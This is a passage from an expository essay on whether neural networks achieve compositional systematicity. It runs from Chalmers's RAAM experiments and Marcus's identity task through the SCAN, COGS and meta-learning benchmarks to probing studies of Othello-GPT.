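Chalmers tried a harder operation on more sentences. Five names and five verbs gave him 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and the 125 corresponding passives. He trained the RAAM on all 250 until it could decode every code back into its sentence. Then he trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, on 75 of the pairs to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive. He gave this network the codes of the other 50 active sentences and passed its outputs to the reconstructor.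 All 50 decoded to the correct passive. Turning passives into actives worked equally well.

*Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers's RAAM generalised poorly when he trained it on only a random sample of the sentences. It attributes this mainly to the number patterns he had chosen for the words, and reports perfect generalisation with different patterns. In the successful experiment, then, the 50 test sentences were new to the second network but not to the RAAM that encoded and decoded them.

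Chalmers argues that the second network can't have been working as a look-up table, because a table of 75 pairs has no entries for the other 50 sentences. That seems right, and a network that output the passive of the most similar training sentence would also fail, since it would get at least one word wrong every time.

But the test is easier than it looks. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random 75 will include about 15 of them. A network could pass all 50 tests with fifteen separate rules, one for each subject, verb and object, and no general rule for passives. One rule would move John from the front of the sentence to the place after "by", another would do the same for Michael, and the two need not have anything in common. Such a network would be much like the patchwork network, which has a separate rule for each name. Chalmers notes that people don't need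 to meet more than half of the possible sentences before they can form a passive. He offers the network as proof that this kind of operation is possible, and doesn't claim that people learn this way.

### Parts that can be recovered but are not present

RAAM codes have functional compositionality, a term from van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). It requires only general and reliable processes for building expressions from their parts and recovering those parts. Van Gelder contrasts it with the concatenative compositionality of classical symbols, whose parts are physically present in the whole.

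Gödel's numbering of formulas is functionally compositional but not concatenative. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵, which is 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers 3 and 5, but the numeral contains neither digit. RAAM codes are similar, and van Gelder's slogan for them is that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". The codes still have internal organisation, which he doesn't mean to deny. Phrases with similar grammar tend to get similar codes, and in Pollack's ten-number network one of the numbers seemed to separate sentences from other phrases.

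Whether recoverable parts are enough depends on what they have to explain. In Chalmers's system, the reconstructor recovers the words but takes no part in forming the passive. Suppose someone gave each of the 250 sentences a random list of 13 numbers and recorded the pairings in a codebook. The codebook would recover the words perfectly, but no operation could generalise over the codes, because they would be unrelated to one another. Van Gelder's requirement that the processes be general is presumably meant to exclude codebooks. But perfect decoding of a fixed set of 250 sentences isn't enough on its own to distinguish a general process from a codebook.

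If the parts of a sentence can be recovered from its code, the code carries information about them, but this doesn't show that anything uses that information. Van Gelder accepted this in 1989, when he wrote that connectionists had scarcely begun to build processes that respond to the structure of such codes. Chalmers's second network is such a process, and its success on 50 new codes rules out the codebook explanation.

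An operation can also depend on parts that it never recovers. If Q has the number 7, multiplying 1944 by 9 gives 17,496, which is 2³ × 3⁷, the number for "not Q". The multiplication replaces the second symbol without factorising anything. It would do the same to any formula with P in second place, so the factors explain why it works even though nobody has computed them. This is a good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for constituents that are physically present and active. But the answer requires that the operation treat a given part the same way in every sentence, and the passive experiment does not establish whether it does.

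Chalmers goes further and holds that his network is in no sense an implementation of a classical algorithm. He grants that an operation that first decoded the sentence into words would be classical processing in an unusual format, but he argues that his network skips this step. His evidence is the design, in which the reconstructor stays idle. But the second network's middle layer might still hold the subject in some units and the object in others, which would need few units because each has only five options. The network would then be taking the sentence apart after all, and only examining the middle layer could show whether it does.

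At least one other study found that a network can extract words from RAAM codes without expanding them step by step. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes the experiment, in which researchers trained a network on 50 codes to produce all the words of a sentence at once. On 50 further codes, the network got 81 percent of the sentences completely right. Its errors usually replaced one noun with another or one verb with another, which suggests that the codes encoded a word's grammatical type more reliably than its identity.

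### A symbol the network had never met

A network that has only a separate habit for each word should fail on a word it has had no chance to form a habit for. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) tested this in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?* They ranked test sentences by how new they are. The least demanding, like those in Chalmers's experiment, are new arrangements of familiar symbols in familiar positions. More demanding sentences put a familiar symbol in a new position, introduce a wholly new symbol, or nest clauses more deeply than the training set does.

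Their task was to apply a rule of logic that turns "if p then q" into "not p or q", and the reverse. The first part was always one of four symbols, p, q, r or s. The second was either a single symbol or a compound of two, such as "q or r". This allows 288 inferences, of which 126 don't contain s. They trained a network on those 126 and tested it on the other 162. It got all 162 right in each of five runs from different random starting weights.

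The set-up fixed a weakness in Chalmers's experiment, because the formulas containing s were new to the encoder as well as to the operation. Niklasson and van Gelder also trained the two components together so the codes could adapt to the operation. In a second version, s appeared in training but never to the left of a connective, and the network again made no errors. That result also met the strictest standard on Robert Hadley's scale of systematicity.

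Crucially, the network's code for s reflected the fact that s is a proposition. Niklasson and van Gelder point out that nobody could use the new word "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb, so they had a separate network learn codes for the symbols from patterns that included each symbol's category. When they gave that network an unused pattern together with the category "proposition", it produced a code for s with no further training. In a smaller version of the experiment, the codes for formulas containing s lay among those for formulas with familiar symbols.

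So the experimenters supplied the category of s, whereas in Evans's test the speaker has to work out how to use a new name from a single sentence. The network still had to return s rather than p, q or r, which the fifteen-habits explanation doesn't cover. A smooth function might explain it, because if the code for s lies among the familiar codes, the correct output probably lies among the familiar outputs. The experimenters themselves say that the network could not be expected to handle a code utterly unlike the familiar ones. A symbolic rule would still work on such a code, as long as it could identify s as a proposition.

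Niklasson and van Gelder concluded that their network had unambiguously met the 1988 challenge, although they had not shown that it could handle deeper nesting. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) remarks that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity.

### An argument that rules out too much

Chalmers (1990) first objected, in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, that the 1988 argument would count against even networks that run classical programs. His later paper explains where he thinks the argument goes wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with a network that has one unit for each concept, show that it lacks constituents, and add that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. These two cases cover every network, and the argument makes no exception for those that implement classical systems.

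Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet. When reminded of Earth, she replies that she has proved it for all the others. Her proof must contain a mistake, and correcting it to allow for life on Earth may also allow for life on other planets. Chalmers thinks the mistake in the 1988 argument is the step from single units to patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn correctly observe that a pattern over many units can lack meaningful parts, but their argument requires that such patterns always lack them.

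Chalmers considers another reading, on which the argument concerns all systems and not just networks. On this reading, the argument is that compositional meaning requires classical constituents and only classical systems have these, so any compositional system must implement a classical one. This version automatically exempts implementations of classical systems. But its first premise is the claim in dispute, and Chalmers finds little support for it in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

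Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn went wrong by assuming that each concept is always represented by the same fixed units. Such a network would represent "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" identically. In a RAAM, the effect of "John" on the code depends on its position in the sentence, so the two sentences get different codes. This solves the problem of word order, but it is open to the old objection that the representations of John as agent and John as patient need not be related.

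### Possible or necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin had foreseen networks like Chalmers's. When a reviewer asked whether Smolensky could build mechanisms that respond to constituents without making those constituents explicit, they repeated that they wanted an explanation of why systematicity is necessary, not a demonstration that it is possible.

Chalmers answers that they are considering the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. In his view, they should ask whether a system would still become systematic if it developed under different conditions. A full explanation would therefore identify a property that makes every network that has it systematic, and show that normal development produces that property. Chalmers thinks connectionists have supplied the first part but not the second.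 For his own passive network even the first part is doubtful, because we can't tell from 50 correct answers which property of the weights produced them.

Niklasson and van Gelder's five runs provide modest evidence on the second part. Each run began from a different starting point and led to a systematic network, but all five used the same training set and method of coding symbols.

Classical theories don't meet the demand for necessity either, as Aizawa's machine showed. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, points out that classical constituents produce systematic thought only when combined with suitable algorithms. If classicists may assume the algorithms, connectionists should be free to assume suitable weights. Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, add that the classical prediction is a poor fit to how people reason.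 They cite a study in which scientists judged inferences of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". Only 41 percent recognised the inference as valid when it contained letters, but 69 percent did when it was about whether a terrier called Rex likes apples. A rule that responds only to form should work equally well on both. Classicists may be right to reply that people have the rule but find it harder to apply to bare letters, but their theory then needs an extra assumption to fit the data, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had refused to allow connectionists.

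In 1994 the philosopher James Garson tried to make the dispute more tractable by setting out criteria for when a network processes systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted their thesis to influence research in psychology, so he looked for a definition of systematicity that would make the thesis relevant to that research. He argued that, under such a definition, recent connectionist results did challenge the thesis. Experiments on networks therefore have some bearing on the question, although no number of successful networks could show that a network has to be systematic.

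## Tests of behaviour: from Marcus's identity task to meta-learned grammars

Niklasson and van Gelder's network could handle a symbol that was new to it because the experimenters gave that symbol a code resembling those of familiar symbols. Without such a code, a network can fail at even a very simple rule. The psychologist Gary Marcus showed this in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

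### Copying odd numbers

Marcus trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When the training set included all 1,024 possible numbers, the network learned to copy them all. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults whom Marcus tested informally on a five-digit version consistently copied the whole number.

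The network's answer is reasonable. Every output in its training set ended in 0, so "copy the first nine digits and finish with 0" fits the examples as well as "copy all ten". Marcus accepts this, but points out that people choose to copy all ten.

The failure follows from the standard training method, back-propagation, which changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always off, so the weights leading out of it kept their random starting values. Training the other output units didn't teach the last one to copy either, because the weights leading into an output unit change according to that unit's own error. The last output unit's target was always 0, so it learned to stay off. The output units share a hidden layer, but learning to copy the first nine digits doesn't train the network to connect the last output to the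 last input.

Marcus describes the limit in terms of a training space, which contains every input whose feature values all appeared in the training set, even if never together. If a network has seen 1010 and 0100, then 1110 is inside its training space, because each digit has occurred in its position. But 1111 is outside, because no example ended in 1. Marcus argues that networks of this kind often generalise inside the training space, but cannot extend a rule like identity, which maps each input to a unique output, to items outside it.

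He found the same failure with words. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", a recurrent network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". He trained another network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan. When first given "John blickets", it predicted "Mary" and "Susan" equally strongly, as a person might. But after further training on "John blickets Susan", its prediction of "Mary" weakened, whereas a person wouldn't come to find "John blickets Mary" less grammatical. This second result is weaker evidence, because the network's task was to predict the next word, and anyone who had only ever heard of John blicketing Susan would also expect "Susan".

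Connectionists can reply that people bring years of practice to such tasks. Marcus tested a version of this reply by training the network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, so practice with the last digit in one task did not carry over to the other.

Another reply is that a better code for the inputs could bring new items inside the training space, as happened with Niklasson and van Gelder's new symbol. Marcus answers, correctly, that any code leaves some features outside that space. But this only matters where people can generalise and the network cannot, even with its best available code.

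The most effective reply to Marcus is to change the architecture. His argument covers networks that train each connection separately. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the first digit can also apply to the tenth. Marcus could count this as a concession, because an operation that works on whatever value a position holds is close to what he means by an operation over a variable. He argued that the popular networks of the 1990s could not do without such operations, but he never denied that networks could implement them.

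### Hadley's three levels

Whether an input lies outside the training space depends on how the network codes it, but Robert Hadley's 1994 scale of systematicity depends only on which words occurred in which positions in the training set. Vegner and colleagues describe the scale's three levels. Suppose a system has learned from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim".

- **Weak systematicity** is the ability to handle new combinations in which every word keeps to positions it has already occupied. An example is "Mary loves John".
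- **Quasi-systematicity** extends this to embedded clauses. If the training set also contains "John knows that Mary loves Jim", the system can handle "Jim knows that Mary loves John". Both clauses have familiar forms, and each word in the embedded clause has held the same position in a simple sentence.
- **Strong systematicity** is the ability to handle words in positions they have never occupied. If Zoe has appeared only in "John loves Zoe", the system can still handle "Zoe loves John" and "Jim knows that Zoe loves John".

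A patchwork network with a separate rule for each word in each position could pass any test of weak systematicity, probably including Chalmers's 50 passives. It would have no rule for Zoe as the lover, so it should fail a test of strong systematicity. People seem to pass such tests early in life. Marcus cites an experiment by Michael Tomasello and Raquel Olguin in which children under 23 months heard a nonsense noun only as a subject and then used it as an object.

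### Grading the benchmarks

In 2018, Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, the language of commands such as "jump opposite left". They divided its 20,910 commands, which use 13 words, into training and test sets in several ways. Vegner and colleagues suspect that a random division tests only weak systematicity. Even with 98 percent of the training commands withheld, test commands without a conjunction still appear in the training set about eight times on average.

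Another division keeps the commands with the longest translations for the test. Vegner and colleagues think this requires at least quasi-systematicity. In a third, the network sees "jump" only on its own during training and must then translate commands such as "run twice and jump". This is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. But Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN, so even a high score on the hardest division is poor evidence of constituents.

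COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, requires a network to translate English sentences into logical forms that show who did what. In the logical form for "A balloon was drawn by Emma", x₁ is a balloon, x₁ is what was drawn in event x₃, and Emma did the drawing. Some tests put a familiar word in a new role, such as using a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Others require new structures. For example, a network might be trained on "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" is part of the object, and then be tested on "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" is part of the subject. Vegner and colleagues hold that all these tests require strong systematicity.

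Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers score almost perfectly on tests that only put words in new roles, but fail almost completely on tests with new structures. This looks like evidence that transformers learn about words without learning general rules for combining them.

ReCOGS, a revision by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, casts doubt on that reading. COGS numbers each variable by its word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so "balloon" is x₁ because one word comes before it. Phrases attached to objects come late in a sentence and their variables tend to have high numbers, while those attached to subjects come early and have low ones. A network trained on phrases attached to objects can learn to associate attached phrases with high numbers, and then fail on "The cake on the table burned" for that reason alone.

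The variable numbers don't affect the meaning, so replacing x₁ with x₇ throughout a logical form leaves it just as true. ReCOGS weakens the link between number and position, removes irrelevant symbols from the output, and separates the effect of longer sentences from that of deeper nesting. The logical forms keep their meanings, but the same kinds of model do much better on new structures. Their failures on the original benchmark were therefore partly failures to handle notation that doesn't affect meaning, and a low score is no more reliable than a high one as evidence of a network's internal structure.

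### Learning many small languages

Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) makes the most prominent claim to have met the 1988 challenge. Its method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network to learn new languages by giving it a long series of small invented ones, each of which it has to work out from a few examples.

In the language they used to compare the network with people, words translate into rows of coloured circles. Four words stand for single colours. Three others are functions that act on their neighbours:

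- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue
- "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red
- "blicket" places one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red

These functions can be combined. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" applies last, so the output is blue green red green. The fourth colour word appears only on its own in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, and the test combines it with the functions.

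Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then translated ten new instructions. Their answers followed the rules 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their errors, people turned each word into exactly one circle, as if the function words also named colours. They also tended to keep the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" required a swap.

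The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode the network received the examples and a new instruction together as one input and had to produce the translation. The same word could mean "red" in one episode and "repeat" in the next, so the network couldn't store meanings in its weights and had to work them out from the examples each time. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on the language they had given to people. They had kept that language's grammar out of the training set.

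In the most systematic of ten training runs, the network's most probable answers were all correct. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to the probabilities the network assigned them, 82.4 percent were correct, close to the human figure. The same kind of transformer, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 examples, got none of the ten instructions right in any of ten runs.

The network's near-human accuracy is less impressive because Lake and Baroni chose the proportion of errors in its training data to match people's accuracy. They gave it the correct target in 80 percent of cases and a human-like error in the other 20 percent. They also compared models by how probable each made people's actual answers. A symbolic program that already had the correct grammar, with the same kinds of error added, did as well as the network, so on this task one could not tell a transformer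 from a program with explicit rules from the answers alone. The network did much better than the symbolic program on a separate task in which people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples.

Lake and Baroni also applied their method to SCAN and COGS. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random division | 0.00 | 0.02 |
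| SCAN, "jump" seen only on its own | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, familiar structures with words in new roles | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Lake and Baroni created the episodes by shuffling meanings within groups of words. In one episode "jump" might mean what "walk" usually means, while words such as "twice" and "after" kept their meanings. The shuffling showed the network which words were interchangeable, much as Niklasson and van Gelder told their network that a new symbol was a proposition. Lake and Baroni think a learner could plausibly discover the groups from how words are distributed in sentences, but their network didn't have to discover them this way.

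Meta-learning did not help with productivity. The network got every answer wrong on SCAN's longest translations and on the three COGS tests with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the test instruction is unlike the examples within that episode. Marcus's limit still applies at a higher level, since the network can't generalise far beyond the range of languages it was trained on.

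### A hundred new instructions

Lake and Baroni trained one version of their network only on correct answers and described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new instructions, keeping the original grammar and examples, and tried each instruction with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

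A noisy but general rule would not normally produce this pattern. Some instructions are harder than others, but random slips should lower accuracy on all instructions instead of leaving half of them perfect and a quarter almost always wrong. The network also failed on some instructions that were very similar to ones it could handle. It could handle "H surround H after H thrice" but often failed on "A surround H after H thrice", where A is a colour that the examples combine with functions and H is the one they show only on its own.

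Accuracy on that instruction depended on which colour was H. It was 62 percent for green but only 16 percent for yellow, although nothing in the grammar distinguishes the colours. Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy to 41 percent for yellow and 73 percent for green, but a gap remained. The improvement is also a problem for the claim of systematicity, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean.

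Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "thrice" repeats a colour. The functions in the training episodes had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. Repeating something once is the identity function, which Marcus's network had also failed to extend.

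Failure at nine is perhaps understandable, since the network had never had to produce a ninth circle. A further experiment found a failure that is harder to excuse. A new network, trained without any functions of length four, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training included both shorter and longer functions.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. During training, Lake and Baroni had checked the network on 200 grammars that differed from the training grammars. Woydt and colleagues found that, ignoring which word named which colour or function, 179 of the 200 used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training. The network could have memorized these combinations and used the examples only to link each word to its current meaning, without combining functions in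 new ways.

They also found individual failures. In one episode the network treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but the other examples showed what "thrice" meant, so a careful reader could have told them apart. In another, it seemed to group the words of an instruction in a consistent but unintended way. Yet it failed on instructions of the same form with other colours, even where the intended and unintended groupings gave the same answer.

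Of these two failures, the errors that come and go with the colours are better evidence against a general rule, because a system with rules can still misread one word and apply the wrong rule consistently, as a person might. However, Woydt and colleagues apparently tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained to make human-like errors, so some of its errors are by design. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results don't have this problem.

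### Whether human errors set a fair standard

Goodale and Mascarenhas think it is fair to demand perfection from a network, even though people got about a fifth of the answers wrong. They argue that the 1988 argument concerned competence, which people can have and still make mistakes. In their view, a network that matches human errors has succeeded at imitation, which was never the challenge.

A network may make errors despite having the relevant competence, so a critic can't treat every error as proof that constituents are missing. Human accuracy is a sensible target for a model of human behaviour, but the pattern of errors matters more than the total when judging whether a network has compositional structure. Errors that increase with the length of an instruction are compatible with general rules, but errors that depend on whether a word means yellow or green need another explanation.

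Nobody in these studies gave the 100 new instructions to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network does, and would have no trouble with four repetitions after seeing three and five. This prediction is very plausible but still needs testing, and they put the burden of testing it on those who claim that the network is human-like.

### When new combinations are guaranteed to work

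Tests can only sample the possible combinations. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) proved a theorem about when success on the training set guarantees success on the remaining combinations. Li represents both the task and the network as graphs of components, each of which takes some inputs and returns one output.

Li illustrates it with a task on three binary digits. The operation ⊕ returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The task is to compute z = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then y = z ⊕ x₃. The training set contains six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out 100 and 110, and gives only the final answer y. The theorem has three conditions:

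1. **Structural alignment.** The network's components connect in the same way as those of a correct procedure for the task. Here one component receives x₁ and x₂ and returns a value h, and another receives h and x₃.
2. **Unambiguous representation.** On the training data, no value of h stands for both z = 0 and z = 1.
3. **Minimised representation.** There are no more values of h than of z, so each value of z has a single code.

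The unseen input 110 shows why this is enough. The first component received the pair (1, 1) in the training input 111, so it returns the code for z = 0, which is also its code for (0, 0). The second component received that code together with x₃ = 0 in the training input 000, so it gives the correct answer, 0. If the network had separate codes for (1, 1) and (0, 0), the second component would receive an unfamiliar pair, and its training would not determine the answer. The general proof repeats this step through the graph until it reaches the output. Li checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

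The second condition depends on the training data. Without the inputs 001 and 011, the answer equals x₂ in all four remaining examples. A network can then set h to x₂, fit the data perfectly and get both unseen inputs wrong. In Li's experiments, a network that met all three conditions got both unseen inputs right in each of 25 runs. Removing any one condition reduced accuracy on those inputs to zero.

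The guarantee requires that the network fits its training data and that training includes every input each component of the correct procedure must handle at test time. Someone must also know a suitable structure and build it into the network, which is feasible for three digits but much harder for English.

Li also proves the converse, that any network with such a guarantee meets the conditions. The proof assumes that a guarantee is possible only if the network's own components received all their test inputs during training, or something equivalent holds. It can then take the network's own graph as the correct procedure, which the network trivially matches. The theorem therefore doesn't show that guaranteed success requires the structure of the task, such as dividing a sentence as a linguist would. It also doesn't rule out success by a network without the guarantee.

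Whether a network reuses the same component for each digit helps to explain Marcus's result. If each digit has its own copying component, the last one never received a 1 in training, so nothing guarantees how it will handle one. A network that uses a single copying component for all ten positions has trained that component on both 0 and 1, so an odd number only requires a new combination of familiar steps.

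### Language models

Like Lake and Baroni's network, a language model given examples in its prompt has to work out the task without changing its weights. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake and Baroni found that GPT-4 reached 58 percent accuracy on their task. That was in 2023, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do. The failures at nine repetitions don't show this either, because they came from a very small network trained only on invented languages. Millière and Buckner report that by 2026 leading language models had matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and that such models demonstrably produce text absent from their training data.

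Nobody can establish which positions a word has occupied in a language model's training text, so Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. In one such study, described by Millière and Buckner, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

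Testers can partly avoid the problem by using an invented word in the prompt, because they know every position in which the model has seen it. But the rules that govern the word may still resemble rules in the training text, just as most of Lake and Baroni's 200 grammars resembled ones their network had been trained on.

How fast a model learns may be more informative than its final score. Vegner and colleagues point out that a systematic learner should need training data in proportion to the number of concepts, while one that learns each combination separately should need exponentially more. With ten names, each new verb adds a hundred sentences of the form "John loves Mary", but a systematic learner might need only a few of them. Maya Okawa and colleagues found in 2023 that the training time image generators needed for a new combination grew exponentially with the number of features that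 distinguished it from familiar ones. In 2024 Jonathan Thomm and colleagues found that transformers learning to combine simple algorithms also needed disproportionately more data. Neither result shows how today's largest models learn, and repeating the measurement on them would require control over their training data.

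## Reading a board position from activations: what probes show

Learning speed is still evidence from outside the network. Researchers usually start looking for constituents inside it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from the network's activation vectors.

### How a probe works

Suppose the feature is whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. A researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences, saves one layer's activation vector for each, and labels each vector with the correct answer. The probe learns to predict the labels from the vectors, while the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. For each list, it multiplies the numbers in the vector by the matching weights and adds up the products. It then gives the answer with the highest total. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network.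 A probe's accuracy is its share of correct answers on sentences that weren't used to train it.

A probe's high accuracy can be weak evidence about the network. If 80 percent of the subjects are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 80 percent. Also, the words of a sentence determine whether its subject is plural, so any layer that preserves the words contains that information in some form. A powerful probe might therefore be doing the grammatical analysis itself.

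In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect probes that memorise labels. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "keys" might always count as type 1 and "cabinet" as type 2, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned labels invented after its training, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. If a probe does well on the real feature and badly on the control task, the feature is probably easy to read from that layer.

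A probe may decode a property that the network does not use. Vegner and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues decoded properties that did not affect how well the network did its task, including some that were only random noise in the data.

### Information, use and error

Philosophers therefore ask for more than decoding before they call a state a representation. Jacqueline Harding set out three criteria for representation in language models in 2023, and Millière and Buckner illustrate them with singular and plural subjects.

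1. **Information.** A probe can tell from the activation vector whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. **Use.** The network relies on this information. If a researcher removes it and leaves the rest of the vector intact, the network should start to make mistakes like "the keys to the cabinet is". Karim Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing information about number did impair agreement between subjects and verbs.
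3. **Error.** The state can be wrong. Suppose the network gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" from the vector, and pushing the vector towards "singular" corrects the verb, then a wrong state probably caused the mistake.

The third condition comes from an old puzzle about frogs. If both flies and the occasional bee set off a certain state in a frog's brain, the state could represent flies and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent flies-or-bees and always be right. Most theories appeal to what the state is for to choose between these readings. In a network, training can supply the purpose, since it preserves a state that helps to get verbs right. The experiment with the wrong verb relies on such a standard of correctness but can't supply one.

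*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, on the grounds that whether a system represents something correctly doesn't by itself explain whether it succeeds or fails. That seems right, because a later layer can mishandle a correct state. But even if the definition doesn't require error, tracing a network's mistakes to a wrong state is strong evidence that the network uses that state.

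### A network that sees only moves

The best-known test case is a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square that players can move to, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares formed a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent after. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that begin with one particular opening, which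 removed a quarter of all possible games. This second network's error rate was 0.02 percent, so it can't simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47 percent. A non-linear probe on an untrained network reduced this to about 26 percent, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the moves. On the trained network, the same kind of probe reached 1.7 percent. This comparison serves much the same purpose as a control task, since the probe had the same power in both cases and only the network's training differed.

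Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to the labels "black" and "white". When they replaced these with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is, their linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy.

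The choice of labels matters. For example, one number in the activation vector might be +1 if the disc on a given square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, while another might be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc would then be black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't compute this product, but a non-linear probe can. The two studies differed in what their probes had to predict, and a researcher who tried only linear probes for colour would have missed the board representation.

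### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board information that the probe detects, Li and colleagues edited the activation vectors. For example, if it is Black's turn and a white disc on B3 lies between an empty square, A3, and a black disc on C3, Black may move to A3. If the disc on B3 were black, this line would no longer make the move legal. They adjusted the vector until the probe classified B3 as black, and repeated this at each later layer because those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier in the game. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

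Over 1,000 such cases, the unedited network made an average of 2.68 errors measured against the edited board, and editing reduced this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned a response to a position that never occurs. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the vector, which reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

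These edits also bear on the error condition, because the edited state is wrong about the actual game and the network's moves are wrong in exactly the way that state predicts. It is less clear whether the network's own mistakes arise like this. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. Their probes can separate legal from illegal moves, but the paper leaves causal questions to future work.

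The network also has ways of finding legal moves that don't rely on the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the predicted moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits still reduced errors on these positions from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network combines at least two methods.

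Many researchers describe Othello-GPT as having a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. By that definition, a probe alone could establish whether Othello-GPT has one. Millière and Buckner also require that relations among the internal states mirror relations in the world and that the network's success depends on this mirroring. Othello-GPT seems to meet their definition too, based on the results of editing its activations.

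### Sixty-four squares and sixty-four variables

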